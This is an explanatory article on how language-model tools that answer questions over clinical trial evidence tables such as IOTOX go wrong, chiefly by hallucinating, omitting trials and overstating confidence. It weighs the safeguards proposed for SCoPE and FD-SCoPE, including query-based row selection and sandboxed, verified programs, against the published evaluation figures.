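# Safety measures for language-model tools that answer questions over clinical trial records

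## What these tools do and how they can fail

Question-answering tools for clinical trial records let a doctor or researcher ask a question in ordinary English and get an answer drawn from a table of trials. Each tool relies on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, which turns the question into steps that a computer can run. In some designs, the model also produces part of the answer directly. The best-documented examples come from researchers at Arizona State University and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They published SCoPE and FD-NL2SQL in April 2026 and FD-SCoPE, which builds on both, in October.

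The designers of these tools accept that language models give wrong answers, and they propose much the same safety measures. How much these measures help depends on what causes the wrong answers, which in turn depends on the records.

### The records

A trial registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States, is a public database in which the people who run trials describe them. Registries hold structured data on each trial, including its phase, sponsor, eligibility criteria and endpoints, which are the outcomes it measures (Roy Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues, 2026, *FD-NL2SQL*).

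A systematic review starts with a research question. Reviewers decide in advance which studies will count, write this down in a protocol, and then collect all the evidence that fits. A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, according to *Chapter I* of the handbook of Cochrane, a global network that produces such reviews (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024). Meanwhile, new trials keep appearing, and reviews can become outdated. One estimate, given in BMJ Best Practice's *Living systematic reviews*, is that 7% of reviews are inaccurate on the day they are published, and 23% present incorrect conclusions after two years without an update.

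Some teams therefore keep a review "living". Cochrane's *Living systematic reviews* says that these teams keep searching, typically every month, and add important new evidence as soon as they find it. In practice, such a team maintains an evidence table, usually with one row per trial publication and columns for the disease, the treatment, the comparison treatment, the number of patients and so on. Each row is a trial record, and the new tools query these records.

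SCoPE, FD-NL2SQL and FD-SCoPE all use the IOTOX evidence table, which covers cancer trials of immune checkpoint inhibitors. These drugs block proteins that restrain the immune system, so that immune cells can attack a tumor. A drug's target class is the protein it blocks, which is PD-1, CTLA-4 or PD-L1. PD-1 and CTLA-4 are on immune cells, while PD-L1, which binds to PD-1, is on many tumors.

IOTOX is on living-evidence.com. *A Living Interactive Evidence Synthesis Framework and Applications* (He, Riaz and colleagues) describes the software behind that site's projects, in which researchers screen studies, extract information from full-text PDFs and run the statistics. The table therefore depends on many human judgments, and a tool that queries it perfectly will still pass on any mistake in it.

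The table is small, with 159 records and 32 fields spanning 19 cancer types and 13 drugs (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026, *SCOPE*). The records cover only 105 unique trials, partly because one trial can produce an original publication and several follow-ups. A tool that counts rows to answer how many trials there are will therefore give a number about 50% too high. The publications run from 2010 to 2021, so a tool could return every relevant record in this copy of the table and still leave out five years of newer trials.

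### Why questions pass through an analyst

Clinicians may want to know which phase 3 trials tested a PD-1 inhibitor together with chemotherapy, or which compared the drug with something other than chemotherapy. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the paper on FD-SCoPE, describes questions like these as typical. Answering each one takes a database query or careful filtering of a spreadsheet, so most go to an analyst.

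Simpler interfaces can answer only some questions. Keyword search in a registry does not reliably apply several conditions at once. Filters work better, but only for questions that the designer foresaw. In *Visual Exploration of the Pairwise Meta-analysis of Toxicity of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, for example, Naqvi, Khan and colleagues built a web page on which clinicians can filter the side effects reported in more than 150 trials of these drugs. The page helps with questions about side effects, but not with questions about comparison arms.

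An analyst also notices when a question is ambiguous and asks what the person meant. Replacing the analyst with a language model removes the delay, but it can also remove this check.

### One question, step by step

Take the request "In small cell lung trials, classify the drug by target class." Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a version of it as a worked example in the instructions they give to a language model, with four real trials:

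| Trial | Drug | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| IMpower133 | atezolizumab | PD-L1 |
| CASPIAN | durvalumab | PD-L1 |
| KEYNOTE-604 | pembrolizumab | PD-1 |
| CA184-156 | ipilimumab | CTLA-4 |

The first half of the request concerns recorded fields, meaning attributes that the table stores. A person with database training would write it in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

```
SELECT "Trial name", "Name of ICI"
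FROM clinical_trials
WHERE "Cancer type" = 'Small Cell Lung';
```

SELECT lists the columns to show, FROM gives the table, and WHERE sets the condition each row must meet. "ICI" stands for immune checkpoint inhibitor. Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into such a query. A conventional database engine then runs the query, and the same query on the same data gives the same rows every time.

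The second half requires a derived attribute, which the tool must work out from a recorded field. The tool has to pick the right source field (the drug's name), apply a rule (atezolizumab blocks PD-L1) and attach the result to the right row. Reviewers need many such attributes, such as the platinum drug in a combination or a free-text endpoint mapped to a standard category. They currently derive these by hand for each question, and Roy Choudhury and colleagues point out that they don't always do so in the same way.

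Target class is a slightly artificial case because IOTOX has a column for it, "Class of ICI". The researchers hide that column during the test and use it as the answer key, which makes grading easy. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues wanted every answer to be inferable from the table, without unsupported outside knowledge. But with the class column hidden, nothing in the row for IMpower133 connects atezolizumab with PD-L1. That link has to come from the model's training or from a written rule. A user can check the drug name against the row but has to check the class somewhere else.

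### Where the errors enter

The most obvious error is including a trial that does not belong. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues put a deliberately bad answer to the small cell lung question in the instructions for one of the simpler methods they compared with SCoPE. The answer includes a breast cancer trial and gives the wrong class for atezolizumab. Both mistakes are hallucinations in the sense used here, output that the source evidence does not support. A tool can return wrong trials simply by dropping a condition from the query. In the same study, language models given instructions but no worked examples frequently dropped conditions or chose columns that did not fit.

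These tools can also omit relevant trials, often for trivial reasons and without any sign that something is missing. One example query in the FD-NL2SQL paper matches the class "PD1", without a hyphen, because the table stores it that way. A query for "PD-1", which is also a normal spelling, would skip every record that uses "PD1". Roy Choudhury and colleagues consider omissions more consequential than wrong labels, because a reader can check a label against the source value next to it but can't see a missing row. That seems right, and it matters for nearly every safety measure that relies on a person inspecting the output.

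A tool can find the right trials and still read the wrong field. For example, "PD-L1" can mean a drug's target or a marker that doctors measure on tumors to decide who should get the drug. The NHS's *Single or combined immune checkpoint inhibitors compared to first‐line platinum‐based chemotherapy* summarizes a review of 15 trials with 5,893 people, which found that the drugs probably improve survival in certain lung cancer patients whose PD-L1 level is 50% or more. In that finding, PD-L1 describes the patients. IOTOX has separate columns for the two meanings. If a tool is asked about a drug's target but reads the eligibility column, it will return plausible labels that answer a different question.

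The model can also make mistakes when it derives a drug's class. Durvalumab blocks PD-L1 and pembrolizumab blocks PD-1, the receptor that PD-L1 binds to. Because the two drugs interrupt the same signal, an answer that swaps their targets looks almost right, but it would mislead someone comparing the two classes.

The table cannot answer some questions, because it has no trials from 2024 and no information on individual patients. Other questions are too vague. In the FD-SCoPE evaluation, 46 of the held-out test questions asked about the role of an endpoint without making clear which endpoint field they meant, and FD-SCoPE scored zero on them. Empty results are also hard to interpret. No record matched 71 of the 1,500 derived-attribute questions, so "nothing found" was the correct response, but a query with a misspelled drug name gives the same output. When the table cannot support an answer,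 it would be sensible for the tool to abstain, or decline to answer, rather than return something unreliable. Roy Choudhury and colleagues list abstention as future work.

All of these errors get worse if the tool is overconfident, meaning that it states or scores an answer as more certain than its chance of being right warrants. Even without boastful wording, a tidy four-row table with one class per drug looks just as authoritative when one of the classes is wrong or a fifth row is missing.

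### How researchers count the errors

Suppose the table holds four small cell lung cancer trials, and a tool returns three of them along with two records that don't match.

*Sensitivity* is the share of relevant records that the answer contains. Three of the four are there, so it is 75%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of returned records that are relevant, here three of five, or 60%. Computer scientists call the same two quantities recall and precision. Because a tool can push up either one at the expense of the other (returning the entire table gives perfect sensitivity), researchers often combine them into F1, the harmonic mean:

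F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 67%

The harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity is close to the lower of the two, so a tool with very poor sensitivity scores low even if its precision is excellent.

For derived attributes, a row should count only if its value is also correct. If the tool has put atezolizumab in the wrong class, only two rows are fully right, so precision falls to two in five, recall to two in four, and F1 to about 44%. A single F1 score for derived values therefore mixes two problems, finding the wrong trials and mislabeling the right ones, and a reader needs the separate figures to tell which one the tool has.

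The FD-SCoPE researchers compute each measure separately for each question and then average the results. The average F1 can therefore be lower than both the average sensitivity and the average positive predictive value, even when the arithmetic is correct.

An average is also a poor guide to any particular answer. Roy Choudhury and colleagues found a sensitivity of about 90% when language models picked the rows themselves from the full table. Most answers might be complete while a few miss half their trials, or a great many might each miss one. A user who sees only one answer cannot tell which is the case.

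### What the designers propose

SCoPE asks a language model to write an explicit plan before it answers. The paper's ethics statement starts from the premise that language models can produce "incorrect, incomplete, or overconfident outputs", which correspond closely to hallucination, omission and overconfidence, and it describes measures intended to limit these errors.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use four safety measures. First, they tie answers to visible evidence by linking each predicted value to a specific row of the table. Second, they expose the intermediate planning and execution steps so that failures are easier to inspect. Third, they restrict execution to read-only operations and add schema validation, which checks against the actual columns in the table, and timeouts, which stop operations that run too long. Finally, they say experts must review outputs before anyone uses them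 in research or decision-making.

For future deployments, they recommend access controls, logging, and clear warnings to users about the model's limitations and possible hallucinations. The ethics statement for FD-NL2SQL makes very similar recommendations and adds that an institution should discourage users from typing sensitive information into the question box. This is sensible because the trial data are public, but a doctor's question may describe a patient.

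The measures guard against different failures. Read-only execution prevents queries from damaging the table, but they can still return the wrong trials. Visible evidence helps users spot a wrong label but, on its own, does little to reveal a trial missing from the answer. Expert review could in principle catch any of these errors, if the expert has the time and information to look for them. Users who read a warning learn that some answers are wrong, but not which ones.

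Whether all this is enough is a question of assurance, which means reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues intend their system for evidence review and trial exploration in oncology, not for diagnosis or treatment decisions for individual patients. They also write that performance on their test questions should not be taken as clinical reliability. The stakes differ even within evidence review. Missing one trial in ten is probably acceptable for a researcher taking a first look at a field, but probably not for a panel writing a treatment guideline.

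The ethics statement gives plausible reasons, but the evidence in the SCoPE paper is narrower, covering only accuracy on 1,500 questions about a single table. The SCoPE paper did not test whether people who see the intermediate steps notice a bad one, or whether an expert reviewer would notice that a small cell lung trial was missing.

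## Selecting the trials that an answer covers

Before a tool can report anything about a set of trials, it has to select them. A mistake in the selection affects the answer, because the later steps work only on the rows that the selection returns.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

A missing trial is harder for a reader to catch than a wrong label, which can be checked against its source value. A reader would notice that CASPIAN is missing from a list of small cell lung trials only if they already knew about it or searched the full table by hand, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

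One remedy is to have a second language model check the answer, but models catch wrong entries much more reliably than missing ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question, and asked models to review the keys. The models flagged wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing items. They also flagged some correct keys. After the researchers subtracted these false alarms, detection on one set of keys was 30 percentage points for wrong inclusions and 9 for omissions, which was not clearly different from zero.

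*AbsenceBench* (2025), a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, tests whether models can find what someone has deleted from a document when they also have the complete original. Models did poorly, and fewer deletions made the task harder, which suggests that a single omitted trial would be difficult to detect. Markers where text was missing helped a lot, but a tool would have to know where trials were missing to add such markers, and it could then add the trials themselves.

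The same weakness appears in medical text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of consultation notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. They measured how often a model scored the flawed copy below the clean one, with 0.5 being chance. Across eight designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

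People may be better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This may not carry over to lists of trials. A doctor expects a note to mention allergies and may notice when it doesn't, but nothing about a list of four trials suggests that there should be a fifth. It is therefore much better to avoid omissions than to rely on someone catching them.

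### Two ways to choose the rows

In model-based selection, the language model picks the table rows itself. SCoPE, for example, gives the model the question and the whole visible table, and the model returns the numbers of the rows it classifies as relevant. SCoPE then plans and answers using only those rows, so it cannot recover a trial that the model skipped.

In query-based selection, which FD-SCoPE uses, the model only writes the conditions. The database engine tests every row against them in the same way, regardless of the row's position.

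Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that helps explain why this matters. They showed models lists of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "has eight or more letters". The models had to list all the matching words, judge the words one at a time, or write the rule as a short program that a computer then ran. The F1 scores for three sizes of the same model family, Qwen2.5, were:

| Model size (parameters) | Listing the matches | Judging one at a time | Writing the rule |
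|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 25.9% | 59.9% | 99.9% |
| 7 billion | 40.5% | 65.7% | 97.8% |
| 14 billion | 47.5% | 76.1% | 99.9% |

The models could write the rule almost perfectly but failed to list the words that satisfied it. When a tool uses a query, the model writes the rule and the database lists the matching trials.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these figures. First, the prompt contained the rule, whereas a clinician's question has to be translated into the table's fields and values, which can introduce errors. Second, the models had to answer without reasoning first. When Chen and colleagues let the models reason, GPT-5.1's score for listing rose from 67.3% to 97.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 88.1% to 96.4%. In FD-SCoPE, the main model, Qwen3.8-27B, ran with its thinking mode off. A reasoning model might therefore pick rows considerably better than the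 FD-SCoPE results suggest, although a table of 159 rows and 32 fields is much harder to read than 15 words.

### How FD-SCoPE builds a query

When FD-SCoPE starts, it catalogues the table's fields and every value stored in them. It keeps the values exactly as they are, including abbreviations and variant spellings.

A user might request colorectal cancer trials that had at least three arms (groups of patients who receive different treatments) and used a multikinase inhibitor as the control. FD-SCoPE first splits the request into at most six conditions. Fixed rules extract some conditions and the language model proposes others. This request has three conditions: cancer type, number of arms and control treatment.

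FD-SCoPE then matches each condition to the catalogue. It looks first for an exact match, then for one that differs only in capitalization or spacing, and then for a known alias. If these fail, it uses approximate matching, which accepts a stored value or field name whose text is similar enough to the user's phrase. The similarity threshold is 0.86 for values and 0.72 for field names.

Approximate matching is off for trial names and identifiers because a one-character difference can mean a different study. IMpower132 and IMpower133, for instance, are both lung cancer trials. Some searches fail as a result, but that seems better than answering about the wrong trial.

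FD-SCoPE then searches for similar examples in a bank of 200 questions that experts have paired with correct queries. It compares sentences by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It retrieves three examples for each condition and three more for the whole question, favoring examples that share a field or value with the condition. The model uses these examples to structure the query, but it is instructed to give priority to the question itself and not to copy values from unrelated examples.

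Finally, the model writes a single query, which for this request would look roughly like this:

```
SELECT "NCT", "Author", "Year", "Control arm"
FROM clinical_trials
WHERE "Cancer type" = 'Colorectal'
  AND "Number of arms" >= 3
  AND "Control arm" = 'Multikinase inhibitor';
```

Each condition joined by AND can only remove rows. The answer includes irrelevant trials if the model leaves out a condition, and omits relevant ones if it adds a condition the user didn't ask for or uses the wrong value. The model is therefore instructed to use exactly the conditions in the question.

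FD-SCoPE checks the query before running it and allows the model one repair if it fails. If the query runs but finds nothing, FD-SCoPE returns an empty result and does not loosen the conditions, because that would fill the table with trials that do not meet the user's criteria. However, an empty result remains ambiguous.

### Comparing queries with reading the table

Roy Choudhury and colleagues compared five systems on the 1,500 questions that need a derived attribute. All five used the same language model. The figures below cover only how well each system found the trials, before it derived any values:

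| System | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Exact trial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-SCoPE | 99.3% | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| BlendSQL style | 97.0% | 87.0% | 76.6% |
| Code agent | 94.4% | 82.7% | 70.9% |
| Whole-table prompting | 90.5% | 74.4% | 46.1% |
| Row retrieval | 87.6% | 75.8% | 44.0% |

The exact trial set metric is the share of questions for which a system returned all the right records and no others. In the BlendSQL-style system, the model plans a filter, while the code agent writes a program to search the table. With either whole-table prompting or row retrieval, the model picks records by reading them. Row retrieval gives the model only the 40 records most similar to the question, so it can't pick relevant records outside those 40.

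The systems that select trials by running code all did better than the two that select by reading, so the approach seems to matter more than the particular tool. FD-SCoPE's sensitivity is only 2.3 points higher than the BlendSQL-style system's, but 8.8 points higher than whole-table prompting's. Its remaining errors are mostly extra trials, which make up about one in ten of those it returns and which a reader at least has a chance of spotting.

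Comparisons between whole systems can mislead, because the systems differ in many ways. The researchers also developed FD-SCoPE with access to these questions and did not tune the alternatives in the same way. A better test is to change only the selection step. On 304 of the questions, they replaced FD-SCoPE's query with model-based selection from the whole table and left everything else alone:

| | Query selects the rows | Model selects the rows |
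|---|---|---|
| F1 for derived values | 78.0% | 67.6% |
| Every row correct | 66.8% | 37.8% |
| Exact trial set | 87.5% | 53.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 92.4% | 77.6% |

The query version scored higher on 121 questions and lower on one. This is the best evidence for query-based selection, at least with a model that does not reason before it answers. The share of fully correct answers fell much further than F1, probably because a single missing or extra trial keeps an answer from being fully correct.

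### Why the scores for recorded fields are lower

FD-SCoPE's sensitivity was only 67.4% on the 1,500 questions about recorded fields, even though these questions look easier because the tool only has to find the rows and show the right columns. Taken at face value, this means it missed about a third of the relevant records in an average answer.

| System | Sensitivity | Exact trial set | Exact match |
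|---|---|---|---|
| FD-SCoPE | 67.4% | 63.3% | 58.9% |
| DAIL-SQL style | 68.6% | 64.6% | 55.2% |
| Few-shot prompting | 65.2% | 59.9% | 49.3% |
| Zero-shot prompting | 64.0% | 57.3% | 49.9% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 68.4% | 60.5% | 20.5% |

An exact match requires the right trials and all the expected columns, though extra columns are allowed. FD-SCoPE scores highest on this measure, although the DAIL-SQL-style system was slightly better at selecting trials and used about half as many tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The DAIL-SQL-style system gives the model eight similar worked examples and has no value catalogue. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason before it writes the query, found about as many trials as either system but usually returned the wrong columns. With a different language model, Gemma-3-27B, FD-SCoPE's sensitivity was 59.4%,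 compared with 63.9% for simple few-shot prompting, which shows the model four fixed examples.

Sensitivity is 99.3% on the derived-attribute questions and 67.4% on the recorded-field questions. Much of the gap seems to come from the questions. Even the weakest system found 87.6% of the relevant records on the derived-attribute set. On the recorded-field set, none of the eight systems tested found more than 68.6%, and all were within five points of one another.

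FD-NL2SQL points to a flaw that would have this effect. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues started with expert-written queries and automatically made one change to each, such as dropping a condition, removing a column or relaxing a number. A language model then wrote a question to fit the new query. If the change removed the condition "phase 3" but the question still mentioned phase 3, a tool that answered the question correctly would return only phase 3 trials, and the scoring would count the other trials that matched the query as omissions.

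It's hard to know how often this happened. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say they verified the questions, while Roy Choudhury and colleagues list any remaining mismatch as a limitation without estimating its size. Mismatches probably aren't the whole explanation, because the derived-attribute questions came from a similar process. Those questions may have easier conditions. Their sample question restricts only the cancer type, while the sample question for recorded fields restricts the drug class, the cancer type and the year. The systems also share a language model, so they may all fail on the same hard questions.

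The 67.4% probably understates how well FD-SCoPE selects trials, but finding out by how much requires checking the questions by hand. It would also be wrong to quote 99.3% as its general rate. A reviewer who needs a complete list cannot rely on either number.

### Names, typing errors and the catalogue

FD-SCoPE correctly answered all 140 questions in a third set of "clinician-style" tasks, which included looking up a fact about a named trial, counting publications and listing trials with more than a certain number of patients. The other systems answered between 127 and 137 correctly. They failed mainly when a trial or drug name was written differently in the question and the table, or when they applied a condition to the wrong field.

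The researchers generated the 140 tasks from templates, and they had used other tasks from the same templates while building the system. No clinician wrote the questions or used the tool. Most of the tasks were also easy, since zero-shot prompting, which gives the model no worked examples, answered 134 of them. The result shows only that FD-SCoPE reliably handles simple, well-formed requests, which is still useful because many real requests are of this kind.

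Real users also phrase things differently and make mistakes. The researchers reworded benchmark questions without changing the right answer, then compared the share of exact matches:

| Change to the question | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lower case | 300 | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| Brand name instead of generic drug name | 86 | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Abbreviated disease name | 76 | 59.2% | 60.5% |
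| Shorthand for the drug class | 81 | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| One typing error in a clinical term | 187 | 61.0% | 55.1% |

Only the typing errors lowered FD-SCoPE's score much. The loss was 5.9 points, or roughly one in ten of the questions it had been getting right. The other changes follow patterns that a list of aliases or a language model can handle, but nobody can list every typing error in advance.

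It is unclear whether the catalogue of stored values explains this robustness. Roy Choudhury and colleagues credit it for the perfect score on the 140 tasks, but when they removed catalogue matching on 300 benchmark questions, exact matches rose slightly, from 62.0% to 64.0%. The difference is within the margin of error, so the catalogue probably did no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

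One plausible explanation is that a model wrote the benchmark questions from queries that already contained the stored values. The catalogue can add little when the wording already matches the table. It should help more when users write "PD-1" and the table has "PD1". Removing the catalogue and then running the 140 tasks and the reworded questions would test this, but the researchers do not report doing so. The argument for the catalogue is sensible, but its benefit has not yet been measured.

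The evidence for the bank of approved examples is stronger. Without the bank, exact matches fell from 62.0% to 56.0%. With half of it, they reached only 57.7%, so a hospital that starts with a few dozen examples may see little improvement.

### When the medical concept is wrong

In *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*, Lee, Jang and colleagues provide independent evidence on how generated queries go wrong. They asked eight models to turn the eligibility criteria of 19 trials into SQL for patient records. The records use standard codes for medical concepts, so each query needed the right codes as well as the right structure.

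Of 760 attempts, 32.7% contained what the researchers counted as hallucinations. Of the errors they classified, 34.2% were real codes used in the wrong category, 28.7% were placeholders left for someone to fill in, and only 8.3% were codes that did not exist. Most of the rest were errors in the structure of the query. Current tools may well do better, because the models date from around 2024 and the test database deliberately held only a small part of the standard vocabulary.

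The researchers also ran some of the queries on real hospital records. For type 2 diabetes, every patient the query returned was correct (a positive predictive value of 100%), but it found only about 3% of the patients it should have (its sensitivity). Checking the returned patients one by one would not have revealed that others were missing. For type 1 diabetes, the same system found 81% of the patients it should have.

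Lee and colleagues think the type 2 query failed because it left out more specific codes that belong under the general one. Checking against a catalogue would catch codes that don't exist, but it would not catch this error because the code was valid but too narrow. FD-SCoPE could have the same problem on a smaller scale, because it matches each condition to a stored value and the table contains alternative labels for some diseases. If a disease appears under two labels and the query uses only one, the database will run the query correctly but leave out the records under the other label.

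### From one table to a registry

These weaknesses matter more when the data come from a whole registry. According to the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a team from Navis Bio has already connected Anthropic's Claude to AACT, a database copy of ClinicalTrials.gov. Users ask questions in plain language, and Claude writes the SQL. The evidence on FD-SCoPE, however, comes from a single table with 13 drugs.

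*TRIALPANORAMA* (2025) illustrates the difference in scale. Its database holds 1,657,476 trial records from 15 sources, in linked tables for drugs, conditions, endpoints and other data. The drug table alone has 404,175 distinct names. With that many names, approximate matching is much more likely to find a similar name that belongs to a different drug. The database also links drugs to standard terminologies, which could help with aliases.

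Linking tables can also cause a query to miss trials. To find phase 3 trials of a certain drug, a query has to join the main table to the drug table, and an ordinary join keeps only the studies that appear in both. The drug table covers about 616,000 studies, so any such query excludes more than a million records. Many of those studies presumably tested no drug, but even a correctly written query will also exclude any study whose drug data are missing.

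*ClinAgent* (Vaccarella, Cantini and colleagues, 2026) tested a different approach to ClinicalTrials.gov. Its model extracts search terms such as the condition and the treatment, and a program sends them to the registry's search service. ClinAgent saves the results in a local table, which the model can analyze by writing code. The analysis covers only the trials the searches retrieved, so a precise count can still leave out relevant trials.

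With Gemini 3.0 Flash as the model, ClinAgent achieved its goal on every question, but the researchers counted any relevant response as a success. Experts rated these answers only 0.58 out of 1 for completeness. With DeepSeek V3.2, ClinAgent scored 0.68 when thinking mode was off and 0.35 when it was on, so reasoning does not always produce fuller answers. These ratings come from just four scenarios and reflect how complete an answer seemed to an expert. Vaccarella and colleagues did not measure what share of the relevant trials ClinAgent found, which would require a full list of those trials for each question.

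## Deriving values that the table does not record

A query can find the small cell lung cancer trials, but it cannot return each drug's target class if no column holds it. The tool has to work out the class from the other values in the row. In SCoPE, a language model does this by following a plan written beforehand. FD-SCoPE keeps the plan and, where possible, turns it into a short program that computes the value.

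### SCoPE's three steps

SCoPE has two roles, an executor and a planner, and one language model can fill both. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe the process in roughly this notation, where q is the question and X is the visible table:

```
1. Executor:  R = E_sel(q, X)
2. Planner:   π = P(q, R) = (c_src, C_rel, ρ, o)
3. Executor:  G = E_ans(q, π, R[C_rel]) = {(r, y_r) : r in R}
```

First, the executor selects the relevant rows, R, without answering anything. The planner then reads the question and those rows and writes a plan, π. The plan specifies the source column that contains the evidence (c_src), the columns needed for the final step (C_rel), the rules for turning the source into an answer (ρ) and the output format (o). Finally, the executor receives only the C_rel columns of the selected rows and gives each row r one value, y_r.

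For the small cell lung question, the executor should select IMpower133, CASPIAN, KEYNOTE-604 and CA184-156. A good plan would then look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Source column | "Name of ICI" |
| Relevant columns | Row number, trial name, "Name of ICI" |
| Rules | Atezolizumab and durvalumab block PD-L1, pembrolizumab blocks PD-1, ipilimumab blocks CTLA-4 |
| Output constraints | One label per row: PD-1, PD-L1 or CTLA-4 |

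The executor applies the rules and returns four labels. This plan leaves out the column on patients' PD-L1 levels, so the executor cannot treat those levels as information about the drug.

The last step returns a value for every row in R, whether or not the row belongs there. If the executor selected a breast cancer trial by mistake, that trial gets a label too. A wrong rule in the plan can cause errors in many rows at once.

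### How much planning adds

The 1,500 test questions cover 31 attributes. Most answers are text labels, but 241 questions ask for lists and 224 for a yes or no. For each attribute, the researchers wrote a fixed function that computes the correct value from the source column, so the answer key follows one convention.

They compared SCoPE with three prompts that ask a model to do everything in one step from the whole table. These are the F1 scores for derived values with three open models, from Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI respectively:

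| Model | Best one-step prompt | SCoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 56.32% | 63.19% |
| Llama-3.3 | 70.87% | 70.87% |
| GPT-OSS | 74.17% | 74.31% |

Only Qwen3 improved noticeably. The GPT-OSS gain of 0.14 points is too small to be meaningful. When Roy Choudhury and colleagues later compared two systems on the same 1,500 questions, the confidence interval for the difference was about two points wide.

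The SCoPE paper mainly uses F1, but Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correct row-and-value pairs by the number of pairs that appear in either the answer or the key. The index rose by 7.1 points with Qwen3, 2.8 with Llama-3.3 and 0.7 with GPT-OSS. For a single answer, it always moves in the same direction as F1, but it rises faster than F1 when the answer is nearly perfect. The Llama-3.3 result therefore probably means that SCoPE increased both the number of completely correct answers and the number of poor ones.

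These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the plan, because SCoPE also separates row selection from answering, which could help by itself. But the chain-of-thought prompt, the best one-step prompt for Llama-3.3 and GPT-OSS, has a slot that names the source column. SCoPE's planner has to find that column unaided, so a tie is slightly better for SCoPE than it looks.

FD-SCoPE provides a cleaner test because removing its planner did not change which trials it selected. On 304 questions, the removal lowered F1 from 78.0% to 72.0%, a loss of 6.0 points (confidence interval 2.6 to 9.6). The two papers suggest that planning adds between zero and seven points, depending on the model. That gain is useful, but many values are still wrong.

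Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tried each model as the planner for the others:

| Executor | GPT-OSS as planner | Qwen3 as planner | Llama-3.3 as planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 74.31% | 75.07% | 75.12% |
| Qwen3 | 59.59% | 63.19% | 62.47% |
| Llama-3.3 | 68.01% | 71.43% | 70.87% |

Changing the executor moves F1 by 12 to 15 points, and changing the planner moves it by less than 4. GPT-OSS was the best executor but the worst planner. Llama-3.3 did worse with plans from GPT-OSS than with a one-step prompt, so a bad plan can lower performance.

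The benefit also depends on the type of question. With GPT-OSS as the executor and Llama-3.3 as the planner, SCoPE scored 4.9 points higher than chain-of-thought prompting on questions about compact fields, such as whether a trial required PD-L1-positive patients. It scored 0.8 points lower on questions that required sorting numbers into bands and 0.9 points lower on those about trial acronyms and identifiers. This is probably because a plan helps a model choose the right field but doesn't give it the answer key's cutoff between small and medium trials.

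### Letting the model write the whole procedure as code

A plan is already close to a set of instructions for a computer, and code gives the same result every time. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore tested a variant in which the model translated its plan into Python code, which then produced the answers. It did worse with every model:

| Model | SCoPE | Code variant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 74.31% | 14.56% |
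| Qwen3 | 63.19% | 48.92% |
| Llama-3.3 | 70.87% | 63.40% |

Their explanation is that the code has to get more things exactly right. It must express the procedure correctly, match the text in the table and produce the expected output format. A model can interpret an unusual entry such as "Pembrolizumab+Platinum", but a program that searches for "carboplatin" or "cisplatin" will not match it.

The GPT-OSS score is suspiciously low, since that model did best whenever it answered directly. A recurring formatting fault would explain the drop better than an inability to write simple code. Although this way of generating code was brittle, the experiment does not show that code is a poor way to derive values. FD-SCoPE uses code more successfully by limiting it to a much smaller task.

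### FD-SCoPE's verified programs

In FD-SCoPE, a query selects the trials first. The planner then sees the question and up to eight of the selected rows. It returns the source field, the rule and the type of answer, and it may add a program if the rule is fully deterministic. The program is a single Python expression that takes one source value, called v, and returns one derived value. For the small cell lung question, it could be:

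```
{"atezolizumab": "PD-L1", "durvalumab": "PD-L1",
 "pembrolizumab": "PD-1", "ipilimumab": "CTLA-4"}[v.lower()]
```

FD-SCoPE has three ways to fill in the values, and it tries them in order:

1. If it already has a program for the same kind of attribute and the same source field, it reuses that program.
2. Otherwise, it tests the newly proposed program on up to six sampled rows. The language model also derives the values for these rows, and FD-SCoPE accepts the program if the two agree on at least 85% of them. It then applies the program to all the selected trials and stores it.
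3. If no program passes, the model derives the values row by row, in batches of up to 40.

Programs run in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they cannot import other software, open files or use most of Python's built-in functions. If a program crashes, FD-SCoPE derives the values row by row instead. The sandbox limits the damage a bad program can do to the computer, but a program that assigns the wrong drug class can still run without crashing.

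The tool reused a stored program for 1,053 of the 1,500 questions, created a new one for 80 and derived values row by row for 299. The rest matched no trials. Each of the 80 accepted programs was reused for about 13 later questions on average, so its acceptance test affected many more answers than the one it was written for.

### What agreement with the same model can verify

With six sampled rows, the 85% threshold requires a program to match on every row, because five matches out of six is only 83%. This catches many coding mistakes, such as a misspelled drug name or a rule that fails on a combination of drugs.

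Six rows are still a small sample. Suppose a program disagrees with the model on a fraction d of all rows. If the sampled rows are independent, the program passes with probability (1 − d)⁶:

| Rows on which program and model disagree | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 12% |

A program that gets one row in ten wrong is therefore slightly more likely to pass than to fail. The test is even weaker for a question that covers only four trials.

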